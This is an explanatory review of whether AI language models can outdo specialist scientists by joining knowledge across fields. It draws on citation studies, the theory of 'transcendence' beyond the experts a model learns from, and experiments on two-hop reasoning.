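# Can AI models exceed specialist scientists by combining knowledge across fields?

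## The claim, and why specialists miss connections between fields

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text, including much of the scientific literature. Scientists mostly read within their own specialities. Some researchers therefore expect that a model could combine facts that different people know and reach conclusions that no single specialist would.

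In the 1980s, neurologists knew of bodily changes that make a person prone to migraine attacks, and physiologists who studied magnesium knew that it produces related changes. Anyone who knew both facts had a reason to test magnesium against migraine, but the facts were in separate literatures with separate readers. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* recounts how the information scientist Don Swanson made the connection in 1988. He called such unnoticed conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge". The claim is that a language model trained on both literatures could draw the conclusion itself, and do the same for thousands of other pairs of fields.

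"Exceeding a specialist" can mean three things. First, a model may know more fields than any one person, which hardly anyone disputes. Second, it may be good at picking the right specialist's answer, answering like a neurologist about migraine and like a physiologist about magnesium. Such a model would beat both specialists on a mixed exam, even though somebody already knew every answer it gave. The theory of learning from many experts treats this case separately. Third, a model may reach a conclusion that neither specialist held, such as the idea that magnesium prevents migraine. The main dispute is about whether models can do this.

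One reason for doubt is that scientists learn a good deal through observation and conversation that they never publish, and a model that only reads will miss it. The same essay also points out that language models learn to produce probable text, whereas a new scientific insight is by definition improbable. Testing is needed to determine whether these obstacles are serious in practice.

### Research taste, and two ways to train it

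Anyone who combines facts from different papers also has to choose which few combinations to pursue, because most are worthless. If one paper reports that A influences B, and another reports that B influences C, a reader can guess that A influences C. In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues call the number of such chains in the literature astronomical. They also describe a trade-off in which hypotheses further from current knowledge are more surprising but, other things being equal, less likely to be true.

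Scientists call the ability to make that choice well "research taste". It means judging, before doing the work, which problems and ideas are worth the effort. Experienced researchers have it mainly for the few areas they know, so a model that had it across many areas would be valuable even if it never produced an original idea.

Whether a model can exceed its teachers depends partly on how it acquires taste. Imitation training teaches a model to reproduce what people wrote or how they judged. If reviewers tend to dismiss ideas from outside their field, a model that imitates them will learn to do the same. Outcome training rewards a model when an answer, experiment or project succeeds, whatever people thought of it beforehand. This is fairly easy in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of tests can check the answer. Finding out whether a line of research is worth five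 years is slow and expensive, and the result is often ambiguous.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried citations as a substitute. From 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv through 2024, they built 720,341 pairs in which both papers came from the same field and period but one had significantly more citations. A model was given the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them, and was rewarded for choosing the more cited paper. Training raised the accuracy of one mid-sized open model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much stronger general model. That model scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training period. Tong and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to fields absent from training. They then used a judge trained this way to train a second model to propose ideas. The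 second model wrote several ideas for each starting paper, the judge compared each idea with every other, and each idea's share of wins became its reward.

The accuracy gains look real, and the transfer to unseen fields is an encouraging sign that taste can be general. But training on citations falls between training on outcomes and training on human judgment, because citations come after the fact but record what other scientists chose to build on. A model that predicts them perfectly has learned a community's eventual opinion, which may well be better than any one member's but doesn't establish which ideas are true.

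Language models may also be better at choosing problems than at choosing methods. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals from six recent models with the papers that human researchers in the same areas later wrote. The proposals matched the papers far more often on the problem and motivation than on the concrete approach or research plan. This is discouraging for cross-field work, because the approach is usually what an outsider contributes.

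### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, explained why specialists miss connections between fields without assuming that they are lazy or prejudiced. People have to learn what is already known before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn. They can study for longer or learn a narrower part. People with narrower expertise can do less alone, so they rely more on teams.

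Jones tested the idea on inventors' patent records, using three measures: age at first invention, which indicates how long people prepare; specialization, measured by how seldom an inventor switches technical fields from one patent to the next; and team size, the number of inventors on a patent. All three rose over time. Across fields, specialization and teamwork were greater where the stock of knowledge was deeper, while age at first invention varied little. People in demanding fields seem to cope mostly by learning a narrower part of the field, and less by training for longer.

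Teams can partly make up for their members' narrow expertise by pooling what they know. But someone must first see that a neurologist and a magnesium physiologist have a reason to talk, and the burden of knowledge means few people can.

### Does crossing fields pay for human scientists?

If unnoticed connections are valuable, scientists who do make them should produce more influential work. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) tested this by looking at which journals were cited together in each of 17.9 million papers. To find unusual pairs, the researchers used a computer to shuffle the citation links between papers, keeping the number of citations to and from every paper the same. They then compared how often each journal pair occurred in the real and shuffled data. The resulting z-score is positive when a pair occurs more often than expected by chance and negative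 when it occurs less often. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

Each paper was then given two scores. Its median z-score measures how conventional most of its references are. Its 10th-percentile z-score shows whether it contains some unusual pairs, which Uzzi and colleagues defined as a score below zero. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% by citations over eight years, so the background rate is 5 in 100. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the hits per 100 papers were as follows.

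| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than the median paper | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional than the median paper | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The papers that did best, only 6.7% of the total, were very conventional overall but contained a few unusual combinations. Papers with unusual combinations and a less conventional core did barely better than average, so crossing fields seems to have helped mainly when the author otherwise stayed close to their own field. Teams of three or more included unusual combinations in 49.7% of their papers, against 36.1% for single authors, as one would expect from the burden of knowledge.

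Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern but found limits to it. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reproduced it in a newer database and found that papers of the favoured type had the highest hit rate in every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, though that rate has been falling since the 1960s. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) compared papers' five-year citations according to whether their theory, methods or results were new. Papers with new methods and results but no new theory earned roughly 40% more citations than papers where all three were new, while papers with new theory and methods but no new results earned roughly 17% fewer. So citations depend on which parts of a paper are new, and a new combination of ideas that yields no new finding tends to do badly.

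Journal pairs also say little about who made the connection. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, went further on this point, using about 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. They separated a paper's contents (its keywords) from its contexts (the journals it cites), and built a model to predict which combinations would appear in the following year. The model gives every keyword or journal *i* a probability θ of belonging to each of several hidden dimensions *d*, which turn out to resemble scientific fields, and a salience *r* that reflects how much attention it gets. The expected frequency of a combination *h* is then

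$$\lambda_h = \sum_d \prod_{i \in h} \theta_{id} \times \prod_{i \in h} r_i$$

A combination is likely when its parts belong to the same field and are already popular. This simple rule describes scientists rather well, because they mostly stay close to what they already work on. Given one real keyword combination and one random one from biomedicine, the rule scored the real one higher about 98% of the time.

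Papers whose combinations the model rated least likely were more often highly cited. Shi and Evans counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 10% by citations among papers from its year. In biomedicine, papers with the most surprising contents were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits. Those with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely, and those with both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits. Altschul and colleagues' paper on a search tool for protein and DNA databases illustrates the difference between the two measures. Its contents were ordinary (15th percentile for surprise), but its contexts were highly surprising (97th percentile), and it became one of the 15 most cited articles ever.

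Shi and Evans then compared three sources of surprise: individuals with unusual careers, teams with an unusual mix of members, and "expeditions", in which scientists from one field publish in a distant field's venue. Expeditions predicted hits best, and the most surprising ones were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. This is perhaps the most suggestive result for the claim about AI, because scientists didn't need to be polymaths. Applying their own field's ordinary knowledge to another field's problem was often enough to produce a hit.

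*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, by contrast, found that the impact of research declines as scientists move further from their own past work. A reviewer praised the data in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), but objected that the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough, that the timing of rewards might explain part of the penalty, and that journals are a poor stand-in for fields. The findings on expeditions and pivots may be compatible, because a scientist on an expedition can bring familiar methods to a new audience, while one who pivots may leave those methods behind. This explanation is a guess, and neither study establishes cause.

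### The attempts that nobody published

A more basic weakness of all these citation studies is that they cover only published papers, and scientists seldom publish a combination that failed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose scientists attempt 1,000 ordinary projects and 1,000 cross-field ones, and each group yields 50 excellent results. Journals publish all the excellent results, but they accept 500 ordinary projects in total and only 100 cross-field ones, because reviewers distrust outsiders. Then 10% of the published ordinary papers and 50% of the published cross-field papers are excellent. Crossing fields looks five times as productive, even though 5% of attempts in each group produced excellent results.

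Nobody knows how much of the real pattern arises this way. Shi and Evans acknowledge the problem, and expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on how much scepticism new work has to survive in peer review. This matters for AI because a model can propose thousands of combinations that nobody has filtered. The success rate of published expeditions between fields is therefore a poor guide to how many of those proposals would succeed.

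*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) counted failures as well as successes. It examined 166 research problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers cash prizes for solutions. The firms' own laboratories had already failed to solve most of these problems. Up to 80,000 registered scientists could see them, and 993 submitted solutions. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had written them, and declared 49 of the problems solved (29.5%).

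Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted, both winners and losers, and received 320 complete replies. Respondents rated how far the problem lay outside their own expertise on a scale from 1 to 7. Each step further away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, after a statistical correction for who chose to enter. The effect is small and quite uncertain (standard error 1.7 percentage points), and it weakened when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams. It is also much smaller than the multiples in the citation studies, although the two kinds of study measure different things.

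People who listed fewer scientific interests were, if anything, more likely to win. Of the winners, 72.5% said they had built partly or fully on existing solutions. In one case, a firm could not work out the toxicological significance of a pathology seen in its research, even after consulting specialists inside and outside the company. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in crystallography.

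There was still some selection, because people who thought their knowledge irrelevant never entered, and Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that beyond some distance the advantage would become a handicap. The firms may also have favoured solutions that looked unlike their own failed attempts. But the study does indicate that the crystallographer mostly needed to hear about the problem. InnoCentive showed it to tens of thousands of people and let each decide whether their own knowledge applied. A model that has read both literatures would have to recognise the match by itself.

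## Theory: when a model trained on specialists can beat all of them

Imitation training can sometimes produce a model that makes such matches, even though the model learns only to write what specialists write. Since 2023, several researchers have worked out when this happens and when the model can at best write as well as the specialists. The answer depends mostly on which subjects the specialists write about and on how the model handles questions that none of them has answered.

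### What counts as beating the specialists

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave a definition that later work has adopted. Suppose that several experts answer questions, and let $f_i(y|x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$. A reward $r(x,y)$ scores each answer, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An expert's overall score, $R_{\text{test}}(f_i)$, is the average reward that the expert would earn on a test, meaning questions drawn with fixed probabilities. A model $\hat f$ that learns from the experts' answers achieves "transcendence" if

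$$R_{\text{test}}(\hat f) > \max_i R_{\text{test}}(f_i)$$

In words, the model's expected score on the test is higher than the best single expert's. This is a fairly weak standard, because the best expert on a broad test may still do poorly on most of it. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, ranks it below "super-strong" performance, in which a model does at least as well as the best person on each question.

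*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can meet the definition. It starts from two simplifying assumptions about the training text and drops them one at a time.

| | Do all experts write about the same subjects? | Do the test questions occur in the training text? | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill denoising | Yes | Yes | Experts' independent errors cancel out |
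| Skill selection | No | Yes | The model follows whoever knows the subject |
| Skill generalization | No | No | The model composes what different experts know |

### Averaging out errors

If all experts answer the same questions equally often, a model that imitates them perfectly learns the average of their answer probabilities. Its score is then the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that perfect imitation in this setting never produces a model that outperforms every expert, however much data the model has.

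Skill denoising gets around this by changing how the model chooses its answers. Suppose three chess players face the same position. Each finds the right move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake that the other two never make. Averaging their choices gives the right move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. A model that picks moves at random with these probabilities is right 40% of the time, like the players, but one that always picks the most probable move is right every time. Engineers control this with a setting called temperature. Setting it close to zero makes the model nearly always pick the most probable move, which amounts to holding a vote among the experts.

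Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. Models trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, reached a rating of around 1500 when the temperature was near zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that this doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. They also found that the stronger players' moves were less varied, so a vote can correct fewer of their mistakes. Leading scientists in one field have often learned from the same textbooks, so their errors may be hard to average out too.

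### Picking the right specialist

Voting also fails when people outside a field share the same misconception, because they can outvote the specialists. Skill selection can still work in that case if people write mostly about what they know.

Abreu and colleagues give a condition for two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $g(a|x)$ be the probability that a piece of training text about question $x$ comes from $a$, and $g(b|x)$ the probability that it comes from $b$, so the two add up to 1. Let $r_x(f_a)$ and $r_x(f_b)$ be the experts' expected rewards on that question. Their Theorem 2.1 states that the model can beat both experts only if

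$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0$$

where the average runs over the test questions. Roughly, each expert has to write more than the other on the questions where they are the better of the two.

The proof compares the model's reward with each expert's. A model that has learned the mixture of both experts' text, and samples from it, has an expected reward of $g(a|x)\,r_x(f_a)+g(b|x)\,r_x(f_b)$ on question $x$. Subtracting $a$'s reward leaves $g(b|x)\,(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))$, so the model beats $a$ only if this difference is positive on average. Similarly, it beats $b$ only if $g(a|x)\,(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))$ is positive on average. Adding the two inequalities gives the condition.

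As an illustration, take a chemist and a biologist who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. On a test that is half chemistry and half biology, each scores 50%. Assume that the model reproduces the mixture of their writing exactly and samples its answers from it. How well it does then depends entirely on who writes about what:

- If 90% of the text on each subject comes from its specialist, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.
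- If both write equally about everything, it scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, the same as either of them.
- If 90% of the text on each subject comes from the outsider, it scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

The two people know the same amount in all three cases, but how often they are right when they choose to write changes. In the first case, 90% of the chemist's writing is about chemistry, so 82% of the chemist's statements are true, and likewise for the biologist. The model extends that accuracy to the whole test. This helps explain why models trained on public text do well on many technical subjects, where experts do most of the writing. As Cunningham points out, they should do worse on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write most may be the least accurate.

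Choosing the most common answer also helps here, but only a limited amount. Suppose each specialist has fixed beliefs and always gets the same 90% of questions in their own field right and the other 10% wrong. A model that always gives the most common answer will then give the chemist's answer to every chemistry question and the biologist's to every biology question, and score 90%. That is far above either person's 50%, but every answer is one that a specialist already believed.

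The condition in Theorem 2.1 is necessary but not sufficient. It would hold if the chemist were right about everything, the biologist were right half the time, and the chemist wrote 90% of the text. But the model would then score 95%, below the chemist's 100%.

Earlier work on machine learning reached similar conclusions about combining several prediction programs. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, assumed that each program $h_i$ had an average error of at most $\epsilon$ on its own domain. If one combines the programs with fixed weights, the result can be wrong half the time even when every program is perfect in its own domain. Mansour and colleagues instead let the weights depend on the question:

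$$h(x)=\sum_i \frac{z_i\,Q_i(x)}{\sum_j z_j\,Q_j(x)}\;h_i(x)$$

Here $Q_i(x)$ is how often question $x$ comes up in domain $i$, and the $z_i$ are fixed numbers that add up to 1. Suitable values of $z_i$ keep the combined model's error to at most $\epsilon$ on any known mixture of the domains, or to at most $\epsilon$ plus an arbitrarily small margin if the mixture is unknown. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) extends the result to cross-entropy, the measure of error that language models are trained to minimise, and to domains that give different answers to the same question.

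These weights are closely related to the ones in Theorem 2.1. By Bayes' rule, $g(i|x)$ has the same form as the fraction above, with $z_i$ equal to expert $i$'s share of the training text. So a language model that fits its training text well will weight specialists this way without labels identifying them. The weighting still depends on how much each person writes about a subject, so it can't correct for prolific authors who are wrong. Some imitation learning research tries to address this directly. For example, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) models each demonstrator as having an unknown level of expertise and defines, for every action, a probability that it was the best one available.

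Mansour and colleagues also worked out what happens when the test is not a mixture of the original domains. Their bound on the error is

$$(d\,\epsilon)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}\,M^{\frac{1}{\alpha}}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible error on one question, $\alpha$ is any number above 1, and $d$ measures how far the test is from the closest mixture of domains. When the test is such a mixture, $d$ equals 1, and choosing a very large $\alpha$ brings the bound down to $\epsilon$. As the test moves away, $d$ grows and the guarantee weakens. If the test includes questions that never come up in any domain, $d$ is infinite and there is no guarantee at all. Many of the questions that matter most for cross-field integration are of this kind.

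### Questions that no specialist can answer

The reason for this gap is easy to see from what a language model minimises in training. If $\bar p(x)$ is how often question $x$ occurs in the training text and $\bar f(y|x)$ is how often the text gives answer $y$, the cross-entropy loss of a model $h$ is

$$-\sum_x \bar p(x)\sum_y \bar f(y|x)\,\log h(y|x)$$

A question that never occurs has $\bar p(x)=0$ and drops out of the sum. If nobody has ever written about magnesium and migraine together, a model that gives the right answer about them has the same loss as one that gives a nonsensical answer, provided the two models agree on everything else. So if training produces the first model and not the second, the reason must be how the model represents what it has read and which kinds of rule it tends to learn.

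Cunningham shows how this could work with a simple linear model, adapted here to farming with invented numbers. A field yields 15 tonnes with both fertiliser and irrigation. An agronomist has observed that it yields 9 tonnes without fertiliser, and a water engineer has observed that it yields 11 tonnes without irrigation. Neither has observed the yield when both are missing. A model that has both sets of observations, and assumes the two effects add up, can subtract 6 tonnes for the missing fertiliser and 4 for the missing water, and predict 5. Nobody in the training data could have given that answer. But it is right only if the effects do add up, and the observations do not show whether they do. If fertiliser is useless on dry soil, for example, the true yield without either is 11 tonnes.

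Abreu and colleagues make a related argument about two-hop questions, whose answers require joining two facts through a shared middle term. For the question "Which award did the screenwriter of this film win?", one specialist may know who wrote the film, and another may know which award that writer won. The training text contains two-hop questions, but only ones that a single specialist could answer.

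They consider two ways in which a model could get all of those training questions right. It could store the answer to each one separately, which takes at least as many table entries as there are training questions. Or it could store single facts and look up twice, first the screenwriter and then the award. That takes at most one entry per fact, plus a fixed cost for joining two lookups. If learning favours the simpler solution, the model will join facts whenever

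$$\text{two-hop training questions} > \text{single facts} + \text{cost of joining}$$

Once it does, it can also answer questions that need two facts from different specialists, because the lookup works the same way no matter who supplied the facts.

Whether there are enough training questions depends on how the facts are divided between the specialists. Suppose ten facts lead into a middle term and ten lead out of it, which makes 100 two-hop questions. If two specialists each know a different half of the incoming facts and a different half of the outgoing ones, each can answer 25 questions alone. That gives the model 50 training examples, and the other 50 questions require both specialists. If one specialist knows all the incoming facts and the other knows all the outgoing ones, there are no training examples, and all 100 questions require both. A model would then have to learn from other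 subjects how to join facts. This is roughly the situation with migraine and magnesium, so the most separate literatures may also be the hardest to connect.

The argument depends on assumptions that may not hold in practice. Each individual fact has to appear somewhere in training. The middle term has to be the same entry in both lookups, so if a model represents one bodily change in two ways because neurologists and physiologists use different words for it, the model won't connect the two facts. Abreu and colleagues also assume the preference for simple solutions. Real neural networks don't store facts in tables, and in the researchers' experiments the model joined facts from different specialists only some of the time.

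Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes the problem easier. If the model first writes down the screenwriter's name, it replaces one question that no specialist could answer with two, each of which some specialist could answer. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns skill generalization into skill selection.

Scientific discovery also requires choosing which facts to combine. The film question already specifies the two facts to join, whereas Swanson had to notice that magnesium and migraine were worth putting together. A model could therefore answer every two-hop question correctly and still never generate a useful one. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover what they call "skill discovery".

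### Copying judgments and pooling evidence

So far the specialists have mostly written down things they knew or observed. A model that learns research taste from reviewers' scores learns instead from conclusions, each drawn by one person from partial knowledge.

In the farming example, suppose the agronomist has never thought about irrigation and guesses that a field without fertiliser or water yields 9 tonnes. The engineer has never thought about fertiliser and guesses 11. An AI model trained on these guesses will predict about 10, even though the two people's observations together imply 5. Cunningham conjectures that in his linear model, whenever people write down guesses about everything, the AI model learns the average of their beliefs and does worse than each person on the questions that person had observed.

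The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose a chemist and a biologist both consider a hypothesis 10% likely. Each then finds a different piece of evidence that is six times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 6). In odds, 10% is 1 to 9, and one piece of evidence raises it to 6 to 9, which is 40%. So both specialists say 40%, and a model that has learned to reproduce their judgments would also output 40%. But someone who had both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 6 twice, giving 36 to 9, or 80%.

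This too is only an illustration, and it assumes that both specialists start from the same 10%, that each has seen only one piece of evidence, that they update correctly, and that the two pieces are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. If both had seen the same experiment, 40% would be the right answer. The specialists would give the same judgments in either case, so nobody can tell from those judgments alone how much their evidence overlaps.

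Denoising doesn't help here because neither specialist has made an error, and selection doesn't help because both give the same answer. If a funder supports projects that are more likely than not to succeed, both specialists would turn this one down, and so would a model that predicts their votes perfectly. A model trained on the chemist's and the biologist's papers at least has the information it needs to reach 80%. The example is a strong reason to doubt that a model could develop better taste than its teachers just by learning to predict their ratings, at least on ideas that cross fields.

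Imitating judgments can still help a model produce ideas. People can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced, because they can't fully explain what they are responding to. Cunningham calls this tacit knowledge, and argues that a model trained to predict people's judgments can search a very large number of candidates for the ones they would rate highest. He cites a 2022 study in which people preferred summaries from a model trained on human evaluations to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming at the same standard. Tong and colleagues similarly trained one model to propose ideas that another would rate highly. A system like this might well propose better ideas than any of the people it learned from, but it would still overlook the 80% hypothesis if its judge had learned to rate it at 40%.

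### Does prediction demand more than imitation?

Besides the human answers considered so far, the training text includes a lot of scientific writing that records experimental results, often ones nobody could have predicted. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting such text can therefore take more intelligence than writing it.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Writing the list is easy, since one can pick two primes and multiply them. A model that reads the product first has to factorise it to predict what comes next, which is extremely hard for large numbers. The results section of a scientific paper is somewhat similar, because the researchers ran the experiment and wrote down what they saw, while a model has to predict the results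 from the preceding text.

Yudkowsky later developed the point with Nate Soares in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an online supplement to their book. In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws that govern their motion. A model trained to predict what Brahe would write next would do better if it worked out those laws. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical version, in which doctors write up cases of a new disease that none of them understands, and a model has to predict each patient's next symptom.

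If this is right, how people prompt a model matters a great deal. Cunningham compares asking a model where Venus will be on 16 June with asking it to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". The question prompts the model to give the answer a person would give, while the unfinished sentence prompts it to predict the observation itself. By the same reasoning, a model trained on text from before 1988 might deny any link between magnesium and migraine when asked directly, yet predict a positive result when completing the report of a trial. Only experiments can show whether real models behave this way.

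Yudkowsky went further and claimed that a language model's task is harder than "being an actual human". In the comments on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one reader called this comparison a type error, arguing that human brains also try to predict their sensory input and that doing so perfectly would be just as hard as predicting text perfectly. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the claim that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. Another commenter accepted that a perfect predictor would have to be extraordinarily intelligent, but saw no reason to think that real models, with limited size and training data, would come close to predicting perfectly.

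The narrower claim, that human ability does not limit how well a model can predict text, seems correct. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that mainstream models have become much more accurate than people at predicting the next word. But it highlights the models' better memory for their training text and for the words they have just read, which isn't the same as understanding what causes the events in the text. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can evidently become good at prediction without finding the underlying law, so the argument shows that a model could gain insights that the people who wrote its training text lacked, but gives little idea of how much insight to expect.

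The argument also matters less than it did in 2023, because developers now use outcome training as well as imitation. Outcome training is not inherently limited to human performance.

### The objection that this is only an ensemble effect

Statisticians have known for more than a century that a group's combined estimate can be more accurate than those of its members. In 1906, Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, as *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* recounts. The crowd's accuracy was not a discovery about oxen, and sceptics are equally unimpressed when a language model does something similar.

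The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a sympathetic version of this case in *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* In his view, the chess model surpassed its players by extracting knowledge they already had as a group, through a process much like voting, and not by reasoning. He also stresses that the advantage disappeared when the model was trained on better players. Zhang and colleagues largely agree, stating that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

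The objection is correct for denoising. It also applies to most of what selection can do, since a model that answers chemistry questions like a chemist and biology questions like a biologist is an ensemble with a good way of choosing between its members. Answering this way isn't discovery, but it could still be very useful to a scientist who needs help outside their own field.

It doesn't apply to skill generalization. Voting or choosing between the agronomist's guess of 9 tonnes and the engineer's guess of 11 can't give 5, and it can't give 80% when both specialists say 40%. To get those answers, a model has to combine the observations behind the guesses. Farrell could reasonably reply that the observations still came from people, so the result is still collective human knowledge. That is true, as it is of Swanson's work on migraine, which drew a new conclusion entirely from facts already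 in print.

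## Training experiments: can a model join facts learned from separate sources?

A model that correctly answers a question spanning two fields may have joined two facts, or the answer may already have been in its training text, which is usually far too large to check. Many researchers therefore train models on invented facts, so that the researchers know exactly what each source contained.

### A fictional world with simulated experts

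To test their three modes, Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a database of real-world facts and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. This gave them about 25,000 people, places and other entities, linked by 54,500 facts of 39 types, such as who wrote a film or where someone died. Each simulated expert had its own version of these facts, some correct and some altered, and wrote paragraphs about randomly chosen entities. The researchers then trained small existing language models on the paragraphs and tested how many true statements about the fictional world the models could complete.

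For skill denoising, every expert knew the same share of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right if it always gave its most probable answer. If it sampled its answers according to their probabilities, it did about as well as a single expert.

For skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters, and each expert knew some clusters better than others. A setting called α controlled how far experts kept to what they knew. At α = 1, an expert who was right about 10% of a cluster had only a 10% chance of writing down each fact from it. At α = 0.8, the chance was 28%, so the expert spread more misconceptions. With enough experts, the model was nearly always right even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, and it did better the closer α was to 1. This agrees with the theory,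 which requires experts to write most about what they know best. But α never went below 0.8, so the experiment doesn't cover subjects where outsiders do most of the writing.

A model that learned nearly everything from people who each know 1% would be very useful, but someone would already know each of its right answers. Skill generalization was harder to produce. In this experiment, each expert knew one cluster of facts and made no mistakes. A billion-parameter model learned from six million paragraphs of single facts, plus up to 80,000 two-hop questions that one expert could answer alone. It then had to answer about 65,000 two-hop questions whose two facts came from different clusters, so no expert knew both.

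| Method | Correct answers to questions that span two experts |
|---|---|
| Shortcuts that join no facts | 20% |
| Training on single facts and all 80,000 two-hop examples | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Chain of thought | over 60% |

The 20% baseline matters because a model can often guess right without joining any facts. For example, if many of the fictional writers have won the same award, a model can score fairly well by giving that award as the answer for every writer. Joining facts silently therefore added about 14 percentage points to the model's score. The model knew almost all of the single facts, so gaps in its knowledge don't explain its errors.

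Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added two-hop examples, as they expected from their theory. But the theory also suggests that the model should have done much better. There were 80,000 examples and only 54,500 facts, so joining facts was simpler than memorizing the examples unless it took as much capacity as storing another 25,500 facts. Real networks seem to prefer simple solutions less strongly than the researchers assumed, or in a different way.

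Results improved slightly when the researchers had another model rewrite plain statements, such as one that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, in several styles, some of them ornate. Rewording the two-hop examples as well made no difference.

Chain of thought, in which the model wrote the screenwriter's name before the award, helped much more. In Abreu and colleagues' terms, this turns skill generalization into skill selection.

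This makes the boundary between the two modes less important than it first appears. Each step repeats what some specialist knew, but two steps in a row can give an answer that no specialist had. A model that is only good at picking the right specialist could therefore still combine knowledge across fields if it takes the right steps in the right order. However, this model knew nearly every individual fact, so two lookups in a row should have given it a score close to 100%, and it scored well below that.

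### Joining facts without writing anything down

Whether models can join facts silently matters even when they can reason in writing, because a model writes down a middle term only if its internal processing has already made that term likely. A question about a film's screenwriter makes the middle term likely, but when nobody has asked, some silent association probably has to come first.

Press and colleagues measured how often models fail to join two facts without writing out the steps. They asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and general knowledge, and the models often knew both facts but still got the combined question wrong. The share of questions on which this happened, which they called the "compositionality gap", did not shrink as models grew. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found such a gap in newer models too, on a larger set of tasks that included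 giving the birth year of a book's author.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tried to find out which step fails. They tested three sizes of the Llama 2 model on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, so they checked whether his name was more prominent in the model's internal state when the prompt mentioned "Superstition" than when it mentioned another song. It was in about 70% of cases. They then strengthened that signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. It did in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

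Both effects occurred together about 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For some types of question the figure was above 80%, so the models had the ability but used it unevenly. Larger models were clearly better at the first step but hardly better at the second. These results are fairly weak evidence that the models join facts, since an answer can move closer to the correct one and still be wrong.

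These were real facts, and a model may have read them together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) ruled this out by using invented married couples. A model learned from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. It also saw worked two-hop answers about 450 other couples. The researchers then asked it to name the city where Russ's spouse was born. All four models tested, including GPT-4o, did well on such questions when they could write out the middle step. When they could not, they did no better than chance, although they had learned the individual facts almost perfectly.

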